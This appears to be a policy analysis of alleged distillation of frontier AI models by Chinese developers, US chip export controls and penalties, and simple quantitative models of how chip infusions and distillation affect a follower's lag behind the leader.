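Presidents Trump and Xi met around the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. They promised more cooperation on AI and a plan for stable relations but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Just before the meeting, the US had announced new limits on China's access to chips, and China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that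 analysts expected these limits and an unfinished tariff deal to test the improved relationship.

Four days after the summit, the Commerce Department put Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba, on the Entity List. Anthropic accuses Alibaba of distillation, but the listing was for a different reason. The department cited a risk that Apex and six other firms would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users, according to *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary*, a report in the Chinese state-run Global Times. Alibaba said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would seek "all legal avenues" to protect its rights, according to Bloomberg's *US blacklists Alibaba-owned company in setback to AI ambitions*.

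### Would penalties change behaviour?

Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* argues that technical defences cannot solve the problem because distillers have much to gain and almost nothing to lose. If distillation saves a company $200 million and the company sees a one-in-ten chance of punishment, the punishment would have to cost it more than $2 billion to deter it. The usual penalty now is a banned account, which a distiller can replace within hours.

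The article proposes raising the cost in three steps:

1. The Commerce Department would add DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to the Entity List, for which it needs only reasonable cause based on specific facts.
2. The president would use emergency economic powers to stop American cloud companies from renting these developers computing power for training, and to sanction the individuals and resellers involved.
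3. If the developers continued, the government would block their property and most of their dealings with Americans.

At each step, the government would say what a company must do to get the penalties removed. Just Security accepts that China might retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals, and that sanctions would disrupt businesses that use Chinese models.

In his July article, Uren predicted the opposite, arguing that the resale market is too profitable and adaptable for anything short of a total ban to have much effect. He considered action against particular companies more promising, and noted Anthropic's point that Alibaba has shares listed in New York and does business in the United States. But he doubted that the administration would damage relations with China over distillation, though in November it risked doing so over chips.

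Experience so far supports Uren more. Zhipu has been on the Entity List since January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, yet Anthropic accuses it of distilling Claude in the summer of 2026. In fairness to Just Security, relief from that listing was never conditional on ending distillation. Just Security's second step would also use a Pentagon list of Chinese military companies, but in October a federal judge sided with Alibaba in its challenge to being listed and blocked some of the restrictions.

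Penalties would probably deter large companies with business abroad more than small ones that sell mainly in China. They would also push developers towards bought logs and open models, where it is harder to prove who trained on what.

### What a cut-off would remove

If providers and governments managed to end a developer's access, the developer would lose any use that requires querying a live model but keep the outputs it had already stored.

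| Use | Lost at once | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | Answers from new models | Saved answers, and models already trained on them |
| Grading | New grades from a rival's model | Saved grades, and reward models trained on them |
| Practice tasks | New tasks written by a rival's model | Existing tasks and automatic checks |
| Engineering | A rival's model as coding assistant | Code and tools already written |
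| Teachers | Closed models | Open models and the developer's own |

Saved answers are easy to reuse, including to train a new base model. They lose value as the frontier advances, because they show only what the teacher model could do when it wrote them. If the frontier keeps advancing at its recent pace of 14 ECI points a year, today's best model will be 7 points behind it in six months. Answers used to teach style or basic reasoning should stay useful longer than answers to the hardest software tasks.

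Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, expects anti-distillation measures to affect some Chinese laboratories sooner than chip limits do. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), he explains that laboratories use other models' outputs mainly in post-training, which produces the updates between major releases. Chip limits have more effect on the large pre-training runs behind new flagship models. A developer that lost access could continue to improve its latest pre-trained model with its own RL, but it would need more of its own chips, or more human experts, to make the same progress.

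## How does distillation change what a chip infusion would add?

A chip infusion is a large, fairly sudden increase in the chips available to a developer or country. An infusion adds less for a developer that already distils if the new chips mostly replace what it was getting from a rival's answers, and more if they help it get more out of those answers. In the illustration below, doubling a follower's chips moves it forward by one to four months, depending on which effect is stronger, while distillation itself moves it forward by about six.

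Economists call two inputs substitutes if having more of one makes the other less valuable, and complements if it makes the other more valuable. Chips and purchased answers are substitutes if a developer's compute-saving factor falls as the developer gets more chips, and complements if the factor rises. If the factor stays the same, doubling the chips doubles effective compute, just as it would without distillation.

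### The work that still needs chips

A developer can pay for Claude to write and clean its training text or run its own model to do it, so chips can replace purchased answers. If laboratories distil because they cannot get enough chips, as Interconnects suggests, they would distil somewhat less if they had more. But this data processing would use only a small part of a large infusion. By the earlier estimate, about 380 chips could have generated all the text in Alibaba's alleged three-month campaign.

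**Training a larger student.** With twice the training compute, a developer could train a model with 1.4 times the parameters on 1.4 times the text. Larger students often imitate a strong teacher better, as R1's did, so at first more chips make the teacher's answers more valuable. The answers eventually become less valuable because a developer with plenty of chips and data can do as well by ordinary training, as Busbridge and colleagues found.

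Chips and leading models' outputs look most like complements in reinforcement learning (RL). In Raoof and colleagues' tests, RL improved a small Qwen model far more after fine-tuning on another model's recorded outputs than it did alone. The effect would be smaller for a company whose own model already succeeds fairly often.

The type of chip matters too. RL consists mostly of generating text, and Blablová and Rahman note that fast memory is especially important when a model reads or writes at length. Nvidia's H200 has faster memory than the otherwise similar H100, and the Council on Foreign Relations considers the H200 far better for training than any other chip available in China.

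**Experiments.** Purchased answers replace only some of a developer's experiments, and they require new ones to find out which outputs suit its model. With more chips, the developer could test more teachers, prompts and data mixtures, which would raise its saving factor. It could also test its own ideas unrelated to distillation.

A company needs chips to serve customers as well as to do R&D. Suppose it has 100 chips and uses 60 for R&D and 40 for customers, about the same split as Anthropic's compute spending in 2025. If it gets another 100 and uses them all for R&D, its R&D compute grows to about 2.7 times what it was. If it keeps the same split, R&D compute doubles, and if growing customer demand takes all the new chips, R&D compute does not grow. MiniMax and Z.ai spent about 80% and 95% of their compute budgets on R&D in 2025, so doubling their chips would roughly double their R&D compute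 unless they gained customers quickly.

Chinese-made chips can take over some of this work. Blablová and Rahman reported in 2025 that many Chinese teams ran finished models on Huawei's Ascend chips and kept their limited supply of Nvidia chips for training. More Ascend chips would therefore help research partly by freeing Nvidia chips. Distillation also helps a little, because it can put selected skills into smaller models that cost less to run.

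### Does distillation itself require advanced chips?

Anthropic claimed in February that distillation at scale "requires access to advanced chips", and concluded that export controls restrict distillation as well as ordinary training. In the same post, it wrote that distillation undermines export controls. Just Security takes the second view, treating distillation as another way around the controls, like smuggling chips or renting them abroad. Both claims can be true if distillation reduces a developer's need for chips without removing it.

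Taken literally, Anthropic's first claim is weak. Collecting answers takes accounts and ordinary servers, because the provider's chips generate the text. Training on the answers takes more, but not much. Suppose Claude wrote 75 billion new tokens in Alibaba's alleged campaign, as in the earlier coding example. Fine-tuning a model with 37 billion active parameters on them once takes

6 × 3.7 × 10¹⁰ × 7.5 × 10¹⁰ = 1.7 × 10²² FLOP.

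A cluster of 750 H100s running at 40% of top speed could do that in about 16 hours.

How much a company extracts seems to depend more on its choices than on its chips. Alibaba is one of the largest companies accused and has the largest alleged volume, as we would expect if chips were the limit. But MiniMax, a much smaller company, accounted for about four-fifths of the exchanges in Anthropic's February report, and ByteDance, which can afford far more chips than MiniMax, reportedly bans distilling rivals' models.

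Anthropic's claim is more defensible if it means that a company needs chips to turn the answers into a competitive model. By Epoch AI's estimate, training Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking took about 250 times as much compute as the fine-tuning run above. The same 750 chips would need over five months to train it, even if every run worked the first time. A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the frontier-sized example used earlier, would take them more than 50 years.

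Chip controls therefore limit what a distiller can build much more than how much it can copy. The opposing view, that distillation weakens the controls, is easier to defend if it doesn't mean that they stop working. The Straits Times reports that distillation could undercut the controls but cannot eliminate the need for advanced computing power.

### How large an infusion could be

Since January 2026, the United States has considered sales of H200-class chips to China case by case, up to half the quantity shipped to American customers, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), but Nvidia said on 17 November that it had stopped shipping them. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department announced a further rule, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. It requires licences for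 advanced chips going to any data centre worldwide that gives companies headquartered in China significant computing power, and for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

"Significant" here means more than the equivalent of about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule is meant to make it harder for Chinese companies to train advanced models on American chips, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). A cluster just under the threshold could still fine-tune a model on harvested answers in a day but could not train a frontier model from scratch quickly enough to be useful.

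According to Financial Express, the most obvious source of an infusion, about 600,000 H200s, was already in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. China had the equivalent of about 2 million H100s at the end of 2025, if the earlier estimate is right that smuggling brought in 660,000, about a third of the total. If an H200 counts as one H100, the chips in Hong Kong would add about 30% to that, and the one million chips that IFP thinks the January policy could permit would add about 50%. IFP estimates that those million chips would provide about four times as much computing power as the chips China could make itself in 2026.

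Doubling China's total would therefore take around 2 million chips, but doubling one company's could take far fewer. At $2 an hour, which is within the range Denain and Wu assume, MiniMax could have rented about 11,000 H100s for all of 2025 with its R&D compute budget. Several large Chinese internet companies each obtained about 10,000 H200s in recent months, according to Financial Express. That many chips would have nearly doubled MiniMax's R&D compute, but would be a much smaller percentage increase for a company the size of Alibaba.

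American companies are adding chips too, so an infusion closes the gap only if it outpaces their growth. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a mathematical model of AI competition, assumes that compute doubles every six months. On that assumption, a follower that takes six months to double its chips only keeps up. The leaders also buy better chips. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* describes the H200 as two generations behind Nvidia's leading family. CNA reports that President Trump has suggested allowing sales of the newer Blackwell chips in two or three years, but only once they are no longer the most advanced.

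### An illustration with a tenfold gap

The numbers in this example are assumptions. Let G be the physical gap, which is the leader's R&D compute divided by the follower's, and let D be the follower's compute-saving factor. The effective gap is then

effective gap = G / D.

Suppose the leader has ten times the follower's compute and distillation cuts the compute the follower needs by a factor of 4, the top of the range given earlier for a whole laboratory. The effective gap is then 10/4, or 2.5. If the follower doubles its compute while the leader's stays the same, the physical gap falls from 10 to 5. The value of the infusion is the effective gap beforehand divided by the effective gap afterward.

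| What happens to the saving factor | Factor after doubling | Effective gap after doubling | Value of the infusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays constant | 4 | 1.25 | 2 times |
| It shrinks as the gap closes | 2.6 | 1.9 | 1.3 times |
| It rises because the follower uses answers better | 5 | 1 | 2.5 times |

If distillation multiplies the follower's effective computing power by a constant factor, the chip infusion still doubles that power, as it would without distillation. The follower is much stronger, but the proportional gain from extra chips is the same.

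Distillation shrinks the computing gap G by a factor of D = G^0.6, which is about 4 at a tenfold gap and 2.6 at a fivefold gap. The effective gap is therefore G^0.4, so doubling the follower's chips narrows it by a factor of only 2^0.4, or about 1.3. The gain is this small because the follower uses some of the added computing power to do what it previously got from the leader's answers.

The rising factor describes a follower that had too few chips to use the answers well. With more chips, it can train a larger student, test more datasets and run more RL after fine-tuning. Anthropic's argument that chip controls also restrict distillation implies something like this case, because a company with fewer chips would save less by distilling.

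The factor cannot stay constant for infusions of every size. If the follower tripled its chips instead of doubling them, the physical gap would fall to 3.3 and the effective gap to 0.83. The follower would then be ahead with less than a third of the leader's compute. Copying alone cannot produce that lead, because a leader's answers do not contain abilities that the leader lacks. The factor must therefore fall at some point as the follower approaches the frontier.

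In the formula, this means D cannot exceed G as long as the leader has more compute and the follower's advantage comes only from copying. The shrinking factor always stays within this limit, falling to 1 when the two have equal compute. The constant factor stays within it only until the physical gap falls to 4, when the follower has 2.5 times its original chips. The rising factor reaches the limit even sooner, since doubling the follower's chips closes the effective gap completely.

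The shrinking formula fails for developers far behind the leader. For a developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute, it gives a saving factor of 16, well above the several-fold saving that Epoch AI considers plausible. With more chips, such a developer would probably make better use of purchased answers, so its saving factor could rise at first.

Chips and answers are therefore likely to be complements for a developer far behind the frontier and substitutes for one close to it. A tenfold gap falls in between, and no experiment shows where the switch happens. The shrinking factor is the most realistic of the three for a company about to catch up, while a constant or rising factor is more plausible for a small company with a weak model.

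### How many months the infusion is worth

To express these gains as time, suppose the leader's effective compute grows by a factor g each year. A follower whose effective compute rises by a factor x has then moved forward by

months = 12 × ln(x) / ln(g).

If the leader's effective compute grows 15-fold a year, it doubles about every three months, so doubling the follower's effective compute shortens its lag by about three months. The assumed growth rate includes better algorithms and data as well as more chips. It is close to the 13-fold yearly growth implied by IFP's earlier estimate that 16 times the compute corresponds to a 13-month lead.

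The table also shows two other growth rates. The slowest, fourfold, is the rate if compute doubles every six months, as in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, and nothing else improves.

| Gain | 4-fold yearly growth | 15-fold | 30-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling chips, shrinking factor | 2.4 months | 1.2 months | 1.0 month |
| Doubling chips, constant factor | 6.0 months | 3.1 months | 2.4 months |
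| Doubling chips, rising factor | 7.9 months | 4.1 months | 3.2 months |
| Distillation itself, factor of 4 | 12.0 months | 6.1 months | 4.9 months |

Each gain is worth less time when the frontier moves faster, because the leader makes the same increase sooner. The growth rate does not change the ratios between the gains. In every column, distillation is worth twice as much time as doubling the chips at a constant factor, because a factor of 4 is two doublings.

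The comparison depends on how much compute distillation saves. If it saves only a factor of 2, distillation itself is worth about three months, and new chips would add more than they would with a larger saving. The next table uses 15-fold growth and fits the shrinking formula to each starting factor.

| Saving factor before the infusion | Distillation itself | Doubling chips, constant factor | Doubling chips, shrinking factor |
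|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.1 months | 3.1 months | 2.1 months |
| 4 | 6.1 months | 3.1 months | 1.2 months |
| 6 | 7.9 months | Not possible by copying | 0.7 months |

If chips and leading models' outputs are substitutes, the same chips are worth less when distillation saves more compute. Someone who thinks distillation explains most of China's progress should therefore expect a chip infusion to add fairly little while access to those outputs lasts, unless the factor by which distillation reduces the compute needed stays constant or rises. If that factor started at 6 and stayed constant, the follower would pull ahead after doubling its compute once, so the factor would have to shrink.

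The starting gap matters less. With IFP's sixteenfold gap and a saving factor of 4, the shrinking formula becomes D = G^0.5, and doubling the chips multiplies effective computing power by 1.4, which is worth about a month and a half.

The chips in Hong Kong would help China as a whole even less. Adding 30% to the country's compute would move China forward by a little over a month with a constant factor and by about two weeks with a shrinking one. Giving most of the chips to one or two companies could move those companies much further forward.

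All these figures treat an infusion as an instant jump, although installing chips and training a model on them takes months. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, extra research compute instead raises the speed of progress, with diminishing returns. Doubling the compute makes progress 1.4 times as fast, and quadrupling it doubles the speed. If nothing else changed, a follower that doubled its research compute would gain a little over one month of extra progress in the first three months and about five months in the first year. A short-lived infusion would therefore be worth less than if it caused an instant jump, and a lasting one could be worth more.

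### Estimates that leave distillation out or count it twice

No published estimate of what a chip infusion would add seems to include distillation. IFP's December 2025 estimate, one of the most detailed, compares only physical computing power. Without chip exports or smuggling, IFP expected the United States to have 21 to 49 times as much of the AI compute produced in 2026 as China. With unrestricted H200 exports, the advantage would fall to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. The range depends partly on how much China wants to buy and whether developers adopt a low-precision number format that makes newer American chips faster.

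Applying a constant saving factor of 4 to this estimate gives an absurd result at the low end, where copying American models would leave China with over three times America's effective compute. The formula D = G^0.6 avoids this because the saving shrinks as the gap does. Even the smallest change that IFP's ranges allow, a fall in America's lead from 21 to 6.7 times, multiplies China's relative compute by 3.1. Under the formula, China's effective compute would rise by a factor of only 1.6, equal to two months of progress instead of five at 15-fold annual growth. These are national figures, so they are only a rough guide to any one company.

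*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models how countries could verify limits on AI, comes closer to combining the two effects by including a follower that gains by diffusion from the leader. Without diffusion, the follower needs half the leader's compute to keep pace, the amount the leader had six months earlier. This matches the fourfold column above, where doubling the chips at a constant factor is worth six months.

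An analyst who starts from the performance of Chinese models can make the opposite mistake and count distillation twice. Suppose the analyst finds that a company with a tenth of the leader's compute performs as if it had 40%, and concludes that the company uses its chips four times as efficiently. If the company trained on the leader's answers, that factor of 4 already includes distillation. Multiplying by another 4 for distillation gives 16, which implies that the company performs as if it had 160% of the leader's compute, not the 40% the analyst measured.

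More generally, if A is the company's own efficiency advantage and D is its saving from distillation, an analyst can infer only the product A × D from its models. Multiplying this by D again counts distillation twice and gives A × D². The same error can occur with months. IFP's 13-month lead is an estimate without distillation, while the 6.5-month lead already includes it. Subtracting distillation's 6.5 months from the second figure would wrongly reduce the lead to zero.

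An analyst can also get the estimate wrong without explicitly adding distillation. Assuming that the company will remain four times as efficient after doubling its chips gives an effective gap of 1.25, which is the constant-factor case. The gap will be 1.9 if the saving shrinks, or 5 if access to the leader's models ends.

Models trained without a rival's answers would give a better estimate of A. ByteDance's models may be the best candidates, if the report of its ban is right. DeepSeek's R1 is a disputed case. Even a developer that never queries a rival's model may benefit indirectly from its answers, through web pages and open models.

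### How many chips would replace lost access?

If the follower in the illustration lost all the benefit of distillation, its effective gap would rise from 2.5 to 10, and it would need four times its original chips to bring the gap back to 2.5. China as a whole would need about 6 million more H100s, ten times the number of H200s waiting in Hong Kong. MiniMax would need about 33,000 H100s on top of the 11,000 that its 2025 budget would have rented.

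The loss would probably be gradual, since a company keeps what it has already collected. Its saving factor might fall from 4 to 3 at first, and it would then need a third more chips to compensate. If the factor later fell to 2, it would need twice its original number of chips. These rates of decline are guesses, but they show why a cut-off might have little visible effect for a while.

More chips might also be a poor substitute for the harvested text where that text mainly replaced human experts, as the earlier comparison of costs suggests. The fourfold figure is therefore an estimate of how much computing power would make up for the loss in general ability, not of what it would take to replace Claude's individual answers.

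Ending access would also change what an infusion is worth. The table gives the effective gap with the shrinking factor:

| | Access continues | All benefit of access ends |
|---|---|---|
| Follower keeps its original chips | 2.5 | 10 |
| Follower doubles its chips | 1.9 | 5 |

Doubling the chips yields a 1.3-fold gain while access to the leading models' outputs continues and a 2-fold gain after it ends. A successful campaign against distillation would give Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy, rent or smuggle chips, but it would also make chip controls more effective because each blocked chip would matter more to those companies. With a rising factor, these effects reverse, because doubling the chips yields a 2.5-fold gain with access and a 2-fold gain without it.

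If both policies succeeded completely, the United States would delay the follower more by ending access than by blocking a doubling of its chips. In the table, ending access delays the follower by about six months if it keeps its original chips and about four if it doubles them, while blocking the doubling delays it by only about one month if access continues. But Interconnects expects restrictions on distillation to be far harder to enforce than restrictions on chip shipments, and thinks that limiting chip sales would have much more effect. If better safeguards only cut the saving factor from 4 to 3, they would delay the follower by a little over a month, about the same as blocking the doubling.

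The new American rule could also turn the infusion into a net loss of computing power. Data centres that already give Chinese companies more computing power than the threshold must obtain a licence within 90 days of 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule also covers computing power rented through an intermediary.

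If the follower loses the half of its chips that it rents abroad, its physical gap rises from 10 to 20. With a constant saving factor, it falls three months further behind. With the shrinking formula, it falls only about one month further behind, because it relies more on the leader's answers. But if it also loses those answers, its effective gap rises from 2.5 to 20 and it falls about nine months further behind. Distillation can soften the loss of chips only while a company still has access to a better model's outputs.
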